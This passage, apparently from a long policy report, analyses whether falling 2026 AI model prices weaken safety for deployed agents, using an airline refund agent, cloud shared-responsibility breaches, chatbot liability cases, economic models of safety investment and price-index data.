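Small models get somewhat fewer tests. OpenAI ran Luna through most of the same evaluations as Astra, including those for harmful requests, users under 18, invented facts and deception. It didn't test whether Luna can control its written reasoning, and it didn't run separate tests for the highest level of biological risk because Luna had scored below an older model on the easier ones. Four outside companies tried to jailbreak Astra, but the appendix on Luna reports no similar attempts. Anthropic tested Haiku's knowledge of weapons only with automated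 tests, whereas for more advanced models it also works with human experts and participants. Both companies justify the lighter testing by the models' lower capabilities. That seems reasonable for weapons tests, which have little bearing on whether an agent handles refunds safely.

Google publishes less. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a smaller model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for its approach to safety evaluation. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the card of an earlier Flash-Lite for acceptable uses and further limitations, and the *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* refers in turn to the card of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives its safety results as changes from the previous Flash model, such as −3.1 percent on a test of text answers. An airline can't use such a figure to compare Flash with Luna or Haiku. VentureBeat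 found in early 2026 that Google also disclosed only relative improvements on prompt injection for Gemini 3.

Reputational pressure also hasn't prevented some poor results. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and sold it for about a year before its successor came out. On the prompt injection test in the table, attackers succeeded against it 83.2 percent of the time. Its list price was ten times that of Haiku 5.5, so a higher price didn't ensure protection either.

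A failure hurts a vendor's reputation only if people connect the vendor with it. When an airline's AI system makes an error, passengers will usually blame the airline, which may not know whether the model, its own prompt or a badly designed tool was the cause. A vendor's concern for its reputation should therefore protect passengers best against failures that clearly come from the model and that reporters or researchers can reproduce.

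### Winning buyers back from less tested models

Low prices could also improve safety by changing which models airlines buy. Nolan describes growing competition from cheap open-weight models and closer scrutiny of AI spending by businesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* likens OpenAI's pricing to Chinese pricing in its title. If vendors that test extensively for safety charge much more than their competitors, that testing protects only the customers of businesses willing to pay.

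Suppose an airline can rent a little-tested open-weight model for $0.15 per million input tokens and would pay up to ten cents more for a well-tested model of similar ability. The airline would have rejected OpenAI's Luna at its earlier price of $1.00, which was far too expensive, but would choose it at $0.20. It would then also get whatever filters OpenAI runs on its service.

The same price cut also attracts buyers from more expensive models. An airline that used Sol or another flagship for refund decisions may now find the expense hard to justify. Suppose that in every 10,000 conversations, agents make ten harmful errors on the little-tested model, four on Luna and one on a flagship. An airline that moves from the little-tested model to Luna avoids six errors per 10,000 conversations, and one that moves from a flagship to Luna adds three. If the airlines are the same size, passengers as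 a group are better off as long as fewer than two airlines switch from a flagship for each one that switches from the little-tested model.

Those error rates are invented, and the first is the least certain, because a model with little published testing may still be safe. Other companies can also test open-weight models. Anthropic's prompt injection comparison includes Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, although it didn't test them on computer use. Some businesses choose open weights for reasons other than price, such as keeping customer data on their own machines, and a cheaper Luna won't bring them back. Hosting providers can also cut their prices in response to OpenAI's, perhaps by running models at lower numerical precision.

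### When the optimistic view holds

The claim that price competition leaves safety intact or improves it is strongest when an airline keeps the same model after a price cut and whoever runs the model doesn't change its numerical precision or filters. Over a longer period, the claim also requires the next cheap model to be at least as safe when it handles the airline's refund rules and passenger records. Vendors' tests of weapons knowledge don't measure safety in that work.

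For vendors to keep paying for safety, sales have to grow roughly as fast as prices fall, or safety work has to get cheaper. Safeguards that run on every request have to get cheaper even if sales keep up, including on small models. Vendors must also have enough profit at stake on at least some of their products, and buyers must be able to trace failures to the vendor responsible.

Finally, the argument holds only if most of the airlines that switch to a cheap, well-tested model were using less safe ones. If they mainly switch from flagship models, passengers could end up with less safe agents even if no vendor lowers its standards.

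## The case that the division of responsibility decides the outcome

Price pressure may matter less than who bears the harm when an agent fails. Suppose an airline's agent can issue refunds and read passenger records, and the airline is considering a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate. Mistaken refunds cost the airline money, so it will want to check whether they would exceed the savings from switching. It has much less reason to look into leaked home addresses, which mostly harm passengers. The airline could therefore switch to the cheaper model with refunds well protected but passenger records exposed.

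On this third view, price competition harms customers when the company that chooses the model doesn't bear the loss if the model fails, or when the vendor and the deployer each wrongly assume that the other has taken care of a safeguard. Low prices can make both situations worse, because a company that wants to save money will first cut safeguards against losses it doesn't bear, or safeguards it believes someone else provides. But where one company is responsible for the safeguards and also bears the losses, cheap models should do little harm.

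In the pessimistic argument, which also relied on harm to outsiders, competition keeps reducing safety. If the third view is right, prices can keep falling without reducing safety, as long as the loss from that harm, or the duty to prevent it, shifts to a company that can reduce the harm.

Businesses faced a similar division of responsibility when they adopted cloud computing. They moved their data to machines owned by cloud companies, which published lists of who has to protect what. Two large data thefts give some idea of how well those lists worked.

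### How cloud companies divide the work

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security between Amazon's cloud business and its customers. AWS protects the cloud's buildings, hardware and networks, and the software that runs its services. Customers protect what they put in the cloud and are responsible for setting up the services they rent.

The division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer that rents virtual servers from AWS (EC2) has to install security updates for the operating system, maintain its own software and configure the firewall. With a managed storage service such as S3, AWS handles the operating system and the platform, but the customer still has to decide who may access its data and choose among the encryption options. AWS and its customers also share some duties. For example, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure and trains its employees, while customers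 do the same for their applications and staff.

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use that application. As with ordinary cloud services, the customer has the most responsibility when it builds its own system and the least when it buys a finished one. For an airline's support agent, a typical division might look like this, although contracts vary.

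| Duty | Open-weight model on rented servers | Vendor's hosted model | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Airline | Airline | Seller of the agent |
| Updating the model | Airline | Vendor | Seller or its supplier |
| Numerical precision | Airline | Vendor | Seller or its supplier |
| Filters for general risks | Airline | Vendor, where it offers them | Seller or its supplier |
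| Refund rules | Airline | Airline | Airline |
| Access to records and payments | Airline | Airline | Airline |

An airline that switches from a vendor's hosted model to an open-weight model on rented servers therefore takes on several duties that the price per token doesn't reflect. The savings may also be small. At 120,000 refund conversations a day, the airline in the earlier example pays about $280 a day for Claude Haiku 5.5, or roughly $100,000 a year. Even if the open-weight model cost nothing to run, the savings would pay for perhaps one engineer to take over the vendor's work.

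### Two thefts from cloud customers

In March 2019, an intruder copied data that the American bank Capital One kept on AWS. Capital One said the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for a credit card. The bank found out in July, after an outside security researcher reported a "configuration vulnerability".

The intruder, Paige Thompson, had once worked for AWS. Prosecutors said she built a tool that searched for misconfigured AWS accounts and broke into those of more than 30 customers (Burnson, 2022, *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack*).

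The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank had not set up an effective way to assess the risks before it began moving its systems to the cloud in about 2015. Some of its network controls were inadequate, and it didn't deal with security alerts effectively. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and its board didn't do enough to hold managers to account for some of those they found. Under AWS's division of responsibility, all of these duties belonged to the customer. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

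This case fits poorly with the third view, because Capital One left the data exposed even though it had a published list of its duties and a lot to lose. A company that bears the loss has a reason to be careful, but it also has to recognise the risk. An airline that puts a cheap model in charge of refunds could misjudge the risk in the same way, even if it pays for every mistaken refund itself.

The fine also did little for the people whose data Thompson took. It was about 75 cents per person, and the money went to the U.S. Treasury (OCC, 2020). A federal court gave preliminary approval to a class action settlement in February 2022, almost three years after the theft.

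The second case involves Snowflake, whose cloud platform stores and analyses data for other companies. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that criminals took data from the Snowflake accounts of about 165 organisations in 2024. They logged in with passwords that malware had stolen, in some cases years earlier. Google's security company Mandiant investigated and found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake itself. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant traced every incident it handled to stolen customer credentials.

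Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, was not switched on for the affected accounts. A valid username and password were enough to get in, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* explains. The criminals then demanded money from the victims. They took in more than $2 million, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

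On a strict reading of the shared responsibility model, the breaches of Snowflake customer accounts were the customers' fault, because Snowflake offered multi-factor login and they hadn't turned it on. But if well over a hundred organisations leave the same protection off, the supplier can probably fix the problem more cheaply than they can. Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for human users in accounts created from October 2024. Customers are still responsible for protecting their logins, but new customers now get this protection without having to turn it on.

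### What a vendor could switch on by default

AI vendors could do something similar. An airline that uses OpenAI's developer tools, for example, has to set up the approval pause for sensitive actions itself. If the pause were on by default for every tool that moves money, an airline that was in a hurry or had bought the cheapest model without much thought would still have a check on its refunds. An airline that wanted automatic refunds would have to decide to turn the pause off.

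Many safeguards are harder to turn into defaults than multi-factor login, which works the same way for a bank and a florist. A filter that blocks home addresses would protect passengers from impostors, but it would also prevent the airline's agent from confirming a passenger's own details. The vendor also doesn't know the airline's refund rules. It can supply defaults for general dangers and general kinds of action, but the airline has to add the remaining safeguards.

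Defaults also cost money. Multi-factor login costs the supplier very little per login, but filters and approval pauses cost something every time they run. A vendor competing on price therefore has a reason to sell a filter separately and advertise the lower price. The buyers most likely to decline the filter are those who chose the model for its price or who assume the vendor already filters everything. Even if nobody hides anything, this is probably the clearest way price competition could widen a gap in responsibility.

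### Where the comparison with the cloud breaks down

A company can check whether multi-factor login is on with a short program that reads the setting for every account. No setting shows whether a model will give a passenger's address to an impostor, so an airline can only try many conversations and count the failures.

Suppose a company handles 120,000 conversations a day and finds no failures in 1,000 test conversations. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 360 failures a day. That assumes the test conversations resemble the real ones. The result is even less informative if an attacker keeps rewording a request until something works.

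A deployer also can't repair a hosted model, whereas a customer renting a server can install an update the same day someone finds a flaw in its operating system. If someone finds a phrase that makes an airline's hosted model ignore the refund rules, the airline can change the system prompt, add a filter, remove the refund tool or switch to another model. But it can't retrain the model, so it may have to wait for the vendor to fix the flaw in the next version.

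The vendor doesn't see how the airline uses the model. Cloud companies don't know much about their customers' business either, but they rarely need to, because encryption works the same way whatever the data. But whether a model should refund $1,000 depends on the ticket, the passenger and the airline's policy. The model would be useless to the airline if the vendor tuned it to treat every refund request as suspect, and expensive if the vendor tuned it to grant requests readily.

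The layers are also harder to separate. A firewall rule blocks traffic regardless of which program is behind it, but a system prompt works only as well as the model follows it. If the airline writes "never reveal an address" and the model reveals one, the vendor can blame a vague instruction and the airline can blame a weak model. Both may be partly right, and the passenger can't tell who is at fault. Limits on tools come closest to the cloud pattern, because an engineer can inspect the code that enforces them. An airline that puts its most important rules in that code knows much more clearly what it is responsible for.

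It can even be unclear which safeguards were running. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American midterm elections. About 14 percent of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface, so missing safeguards may not explain the errors.

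Anthropic's response still matters to deployers because businesses connect their own software to Claude through the developer interface. An airline might try Claude on Anthropic's website, like the answers, and then build its agent through the developer interface, which may have fewer safeguards than the website. The researchers in this case set out to test accuracy, yet they and the vendor disagreed about what the test had covered. An airline's purchasing department is unlikely to understand its own trial any better unless the vendor lists which safeguards run on which service.

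### Who pays when the agent is wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot that had given Moffatt false advice. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted that page more than the chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

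No vendor was involved in the case. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal decided without knowing. A passenger with a similar complaint about a modern agent could therefore claim against the airline without finding out which model it runs on or whose mistake it was. The loss then falls on the company that chose the model, as it should under the third view.

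The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, though, so other courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada also relied on terms in its published conditions of carriage without submitting them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether such terms could make the passenger bear the loss.

The larger problem is that few people would go as far as Moffatt, who spent months emailing the airline, turned down a $200 coupon and then brought a claim without a lawyer. Suppose one in 20 misled passengers did the same, and each had lost C$650.88, as he did. The airline would pay about C$41 per misled passenger, and passengers would bear most of the loss even though the law is on their side. An airline calculating what a safer model is worth to it will use the C$41. The figure would be higher if the airline also lost customers over the bad advice, but some passengers never learn that the advice was wrong.

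An airline that has to pay may try to recover the money from its vendor. Business software contracts commonly cap what a supplier can owe, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, so a cheaper model comes with less protection. The airline with 120,000 conversations a day could recover at most about $100,000 if it used Haiku, compared with about $7.3 million if it used Claude Fable 5.2. An 80 percent price cut would lower the cap by 80 percent even if the agent served just as many passengers, leaving the airline to bear a larger share of any large loss. That may be acceptable for mistaken refunds, which the airline can limit in code, but it is less acceptable for a flaw in the model that only the vendor can repair.

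Lawmakers have also shifted some of the loss. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law rules out the defence that Air Canada came close to making, but it doesn't settle how a vendor and a deployer should divide the damages.

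The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted personal files. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can be liable as its manufacturer, which could matter to a business that retrains an open-weight model. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a passenger in Moffatt's position couldn't claim under it. The EU's AI Act adds little for ordinary customer service, because most of its duties for deployers concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit.

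### When the vendor leaves the work to the deployer

If the law puts the duty on the deployer alone, the vendor may do less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how such a rule can leave customers worse off than no rule. In the simplest version of their model, one vendor and one deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The vendor then sets the product's initial level of safety, and the deployer can raise it. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level. Each company's cost is the square of its own contribution, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

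Suppose the revenue equals the final safety level and the companies split it equally. Each company then earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. Each stops at 0.25, because adding more would cost more than it earns, so the final level is 0.50. Now suppose a regulator bars the deployer from selling any product with a safety level below 0.49. This rule seems harmless because the product already exceeds the minimum.

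| | No rule | Deployer must reach 0.49 | Deployer must reach 0.38 | Vendor must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Deployer's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Vendor's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.250 |
| Deployer's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.250 |

Without the rule, if the vendor did nothing, the product's safety would be 0.25, because the deployer would still add only 0.25. With the rule, the deployer has to raise the product to the minimum or leave the market, so the vendor can do nothing and still collect half the revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, while a minimum above 0.50 requires it to be safer than it was before.

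Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. A larger vendor share widens the range of harmful rules. In their example with a minimum of 0.49, where the companies also bargain over the split, the final level is again 0.49 and the vendor gets about 88 percent of the revenue.

The last column shows that if the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, the product becomes twice as safe and both companies earn more. Each would have liked the other to do more from the start, but neither could count on it. A rule that binds both solves that problem, which may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

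### When competing deployers bear the loss

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion with a model of one vendor and several competing deployers. In its example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The vendor first decides how much safety work to do. Each agency then bargains with the vendor over the fee, adds its own safety work and decides how much to sell.

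Only the agencies face fines or a damaged reputation when accidents happen. The vendor still has a reason to make its model safer, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the vendor can take part of that saving by charging a higher fee.

Competition has two opposite effects on the agencies. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agencies as a group gain nothing when customers switch between them, so each does more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies that sell close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency that lowers its accident costs gains about 3.7 times as much as the industry as a whole.

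But more rivals also mean fewer sales for each agency, and so fewer accidents to prevent. If doubling the safety work halves the avoidable accident costs, the level of safety each agency aims for falls by about 20 percent when the number of agencies rises from two to five, and by almost 40 percent when it rises to ten. So agencies in a crowded market may do more safety work than is best for the industry's profit, but less than they would with fewer competitors. With enough agencies, the trend can reverse, because the vendor can then earn more from safety work that benefits all of them.

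The vendor tends to do too little safety work, because it gets only part of what it saves the agencies. Suppose the vendor and the agencies have equal bargaining power, and 100 of the vendor's general training examples are worth ten of the agencies' own. With a flat subscription fee, the vendor does a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. With fees per token, the usual arrangement, it does about an eighth in the five-agency example. A higher fee per token raises the agencies' costs of serving each customer, so the vendor can't claim as much of the saving.

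As long as the agencies top up the vendor's work, this shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe. If the vendor does all the work, the agencies don't make up the shortfall, and customers may notice the difference.

### Why the two models disagree

A weak rule never backfires in Tsoy's model, but it can in the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of both competition and a direct account of bargaining. However, Laufer and colleagues do let the companies bargain over the revenue, and the shape of the costs alone seems to explain the difference.

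In Tsoy's model, an agency can buy more safety work at a constant price. It aims for a certain total level and fills whatever gap the vendor leaves, whether or not a rule requires it, so a required minimum makes the chatbot safer only if it is above that level. In the earlier model, each further improvement costs the deployer more than the last, so the deployer doesn't make up for a vendor that does too little safety work unless a regulator forces it to. This would be true even if the deployer had ten competitors.

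Each description fits a different part of an airline's agent. The airline can add filters and spending limits on the refund tool until it is satisfied, which is close to Tsoy's version. Resistance to manipulation is closer to Laufer and colleagues' version, because an airline that can't retrain the model will find each further improvement harder. If so, a rule that applied only to airlines would be most likely to backfire where passengers depend most on the vendor's training.

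Tsoy also considers competition among several vendors, and finds that it lowers their fees but doesn't change the amount of safety work. A rival's offer helps an agency bargain for a lower fee, but it doesn't change how much money a safer model would save the agency, and the agency pays the vendor for that saving. This result is very favourable to the optimists, but it holds only if switching vendors costs something. Otherwise, vendors would undercut one another until they earned nothing and left the market.

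Open-weight models have the same effect on fees when agencies use them only to bargain with vendors. If agencies switch to one, they lose the vendor's extra safety work, and their chatbots become less safe wherever the vendor had been doing more than the agencies would do themselves.

In Tsoy's model, the legal division of liability between the vendor and the deploying agencies matters little when they also negotiate how much safety work the agencies will do. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the vendor, the vendor raises its fee to cover the new risk, and the amount of safety work stays the same. Adding new liability, however, leads the companies to do more safety work if that work can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks their business and leaves them with less reason to invest.

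So the third view may have to focus on how much of the harm the airline and its vendor pay for together, rather than how they divide the cost. In the earlier example, neither company pays the C$610 that the average misled passenger never gets back, and no contract between them will change that. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out such harm to customers. In an extension that includes it, the best amount of safety work is usually higher when more work could prevent most of the harm.

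All these results assume that each agency knows how safe the vendor's model is when it negotiates the fee. If it doesn't, the lemons problem returns. Most airlines would also struggle to negotiate as Tsoy describes. A large airline might get a vendor to accept more liability or switch on an extra filter, but a small one pays the list price and accepts the standard terms. For small deployers, the vendor's defaults probably affect the outcome more than the contract does.

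## Do businesses move to cheaper models when prices fall?

Businesses moved some work to cheaper models in 2026, but vendors' price cuts probably explain more of the fall in what businesses paid. The cause matters to an airline's passengers, for example, because they get a different agent if the airline switches to a cheaper model. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, and there is far less on customer service.

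### The price war of 2026

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash, an open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI announced two months later, cost about seven times as much for input and 21 times as much for output. The prices below come mainly from a timeline in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

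| Date in 2026 | Event | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 30 June | Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary rate | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra from $2.50 and $15 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
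| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's temporary rate permanent | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; Opus 5 cost $5 and $25 | $4.00 | $20.00 |

Sonnet 5's prices were due to rise to $3 and $15 on 1 September, but Anthropic cancelled the increase three weeks beforehand, according to a changelog entry in its *Claude Sonnet 5*. Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash in July at $1.50 per million input tokens and halved the price within weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The discount also covers Gemini 3.7 Flash and ends on 1 January 2027, when both prices double.

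The most expensive models got cheaper later and by less. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each cost $10 and $50 in early September, and by November their successors cost $8 and $40. At the end of November, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) still described a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chinese companies put pressure on the American labs. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) names Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models for less money, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. When OpenAI cut prices in July, it published a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf points out that Luna, at its old price, would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart.

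The refund conversation priced earlier cost 2.5 cents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in June and 0.23 cents on its GPT-6 Luna in September, compared with 0.20 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash at its April price. An airline choosing on price alone had a strong reason to pick DeepSeek in June and almost none by the end of September.

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices in July even though few businesses had left them. Before the cuts, Ramp saw no sign that Chinese models had hurt either company's adoption, and thought this helped explain why there had been no broad price cuts. The threat of losing customers, along with the rivalry between the two companies, may have been enough to prompt the July cuts.

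### How much an airline saves by trading down

Price cuts can make switching to a cheaper model more or less attractive, depending on which models get cheaper. Here is what the same refund conversation costs on OpenAI's Sol and Luna models, at the list prices on each date and excluding the surcharge for storing text in the cache.

| Prices from | Sol | Luna | Saving from using Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
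| 26 June | 12.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 30 July | 12.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 21 August | 9.2 cents | 0.5 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 29 September | 4.3 cents | 0.2 cents | 4.1 cents |

The last row uses GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week after GPT-6 Sol disappointed users. An airline handling 120,000 conversations a day on Sol could have saved $12,000 a day by moving to Luna in June and $14,400 in early August. By the end of September, the saving had fallen to about $4,900.

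The airline has to weigh the cents it would save by moving to Luna against the cost of worse answers. Suppose Luna's extra mistakes would cost it six cents per conversation on average. Moving would have saved money overall in June, when Luna was ten cents cheaper per conversation, but not at the end of September, when it was about four cents cheaper. The move became less worthwhile even though the ratio between the prices grew, with Sol costing five times as much as Luna per conversation in June and almost 19 times as much in September.

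Falling prices can also lead a business to switch to a higher-tier model. In August, an airline using the mid-tier Terra paid $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. From late September, it could have used GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 and $10.

### Price cuts or a different mix of models

Ramp publishes the most detailed public figures on what businesses pay for AI models. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Frontier models, which Ramp defines as Opus, Fable and Sol, fell from 53 percent of tokens at their August peak to 45 percent about a month later. In an interview for Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026), Ramp's economist, Kharazian, attributed the falling price to both price cuts and businesses switching to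 cheaper models.

A calculation with invented prices can separate the two. Suppose frontier models cost $2.00 per million tokens on average and all others cost $0.25. Vendors then cut these prices to $1.60 and $0.15.

| | Frontier share of tokens | Average price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53% | $1.18 | |
| Only the shares change | 45% | $1.04 | −12% |
| Only the prices change | 53% | $0.92 | −22% |
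| Both change | 45% | $0.80 | −32% |

The 12 percent depends only slightly on the invented prices. Even if the other models were free, a fall in the frontier share from 53 to 45 percent would lower the average price by only 15 percent. Roytburg reports that between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell by 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic. Moving away from frontier models therefore probably explains only part of the decline. Switching to lower-priced models within the cheaper group, for example from Terra to Luna, could explain some of the rest.

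The longer trend also suggests that the average price fell because of price cuts. Although the frontier share dropped in August, Ramp notes that it was still higher in early September than at the start of July. So over the summer, businesses shifted slightly towards frontier models while the average price fell.

Caching can also lower the average price. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Chris Clark of OpenRouter links part of the decline to agents that work through long tasks and reuse much of the same text. At Luna's August rates of $0.20 for fresh input and $0.02 for cached input, raising the cached share from 50 to 80 percent cuts the average input price by about half.

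Some of the apparent price cuts were changes of model, such as from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna. The price indexes can't separate these changes from price cuts on an unchanged model.

Prices kept falling in the autumn. Phillips reported that by late October Ramp's index was 48 percent below its peak. Newer data put that peak at $1.22 in late February. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, then found a further drop of 21 percent in the month to 11 November. These figures suggest a price of roughly $0.50.

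Meanwhile, the frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7 percent in September to 69.5 percent in October. Businesses may have been switching to frontier models, but the share can also rise without any switching if the other models' prices fall. In the example above, frontier models receive 45 percent of tokens and account for 87 percent of spending. If the price of the other models falls from $0.25 to $0.15 and nothing else changes, the frontier share of spending rises to 92 percent.

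### Whose prices these are

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for managing expenses. Its index uses transactions at more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The figures on individual models come only from customers of a Ramp product for managing token spending. Ramp acknowledges in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that this group leans towards technology companies.

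A few heavy users also account for most of the spending. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the median business in this top group spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. A retailer with a modest support agent could therefore switch models without visibly changing Ramp's average.

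Tunguz (2026) points out in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that Ramp's corporate card data miss contracts signed directly with vendors and purchases through cloud marketplaces. These sales bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Ramp's price index also covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so if a business moves its support agent to DeepSeek, the agent's tokens drop out of the average.

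Other companies' data cover different buyers and different months.

| Data | Whose purchases | Period in 2026 | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| YipitData | Large cloud customers and developers on OpenRouter | January to May | −6% |
| Ramp | American businesses, leaning towards technology | March to early September | −41% |
| Silicon Data | A broad mix of models, weighted by volume | Late May to late October | −54% |
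| Vercel | Applications that use its gateway | July | −13.6% |

YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) found that developers on OpenRouter moved quickly to cheaper models, and the average price there fell by about 15 percent in the first three months of the year. Large companies that bought through cloud providers shifted towards expensive models, and their prices hardly changed. YipitData suggests they cared more about reliability, performance, governance and trust in the vendor than about the cost of tokens. If so, a large airline would be less likely to switch to a cheaper model than a small software company. But the data end in May, before the big price cuts, so they don't show how large companies responded.

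Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers traffic from applications in use, so it is closer to customer-facing systems. In July, spending rose by 37 percent while the cost per token fell by 13.6 percent, so the number of tokens must have grown by almost 60 percent. By October, the cost per token had fallen to 43 percent of its April level, according to a Vercel chart that Woolf reproduces.

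All of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. YipitData sells the data it describes, and its post argues that list prices alone are misleading. Vercel's gateway makes it easy to switch between models, so reports of heavy switching promote its product. Ramp's customers pay it to help control their costs. The figures are still useful, especially since Ramp and Vercel both found large declines in different samples. They can also change after publication. Ramp raised its July estimate for the heaviest spenders from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee when late transactions came in.

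### How many businesses use Chinese and open-weight models

Ramp estimates that only 3.6 percent of businesses on its platform used open-source or Chinese models in August. It can't observe this use directly, so it counts businesses that pay for platforms such as OpenRouter. Ramp thinks the true figure is probably lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed models. It could also be higher, because the count misses companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers or rent one through AWS.

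Two Republican chairs of US House committees describe much wider adoption of Chinese open-weight models in findings published on 20 November. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that, according to the chairs, start-ups and large companies alike were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. They consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

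These accounts are compatible, because three well-known companies can use Chinese models even if 96 percent of businesses don't. The Ramp customers that do use them also tend to be the kind of company the chairs name. In June, the businesses that used such platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all businesses that paid for AI. Ramp found that 96.4 percent of the businesses on these platforms also used the American vendors OpenAI or Anthropic.

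Heavy users like these make it important to know whether a figure counts businesses, tokens or dollars. Suppose 964 of 1,000 businesses each buy one million tokens a month from closed models. The other 36 each buy 100 million tokens, half of them from open-weight models. If open-weight tokens cost $0.15 per million and closed ones cost $1.50, open-weight models have:

| Measure | Open-weight share |
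|---|---|
| Businesses that use them | 3.6% |
| Tokens | 39% |
| Spending | 6% |

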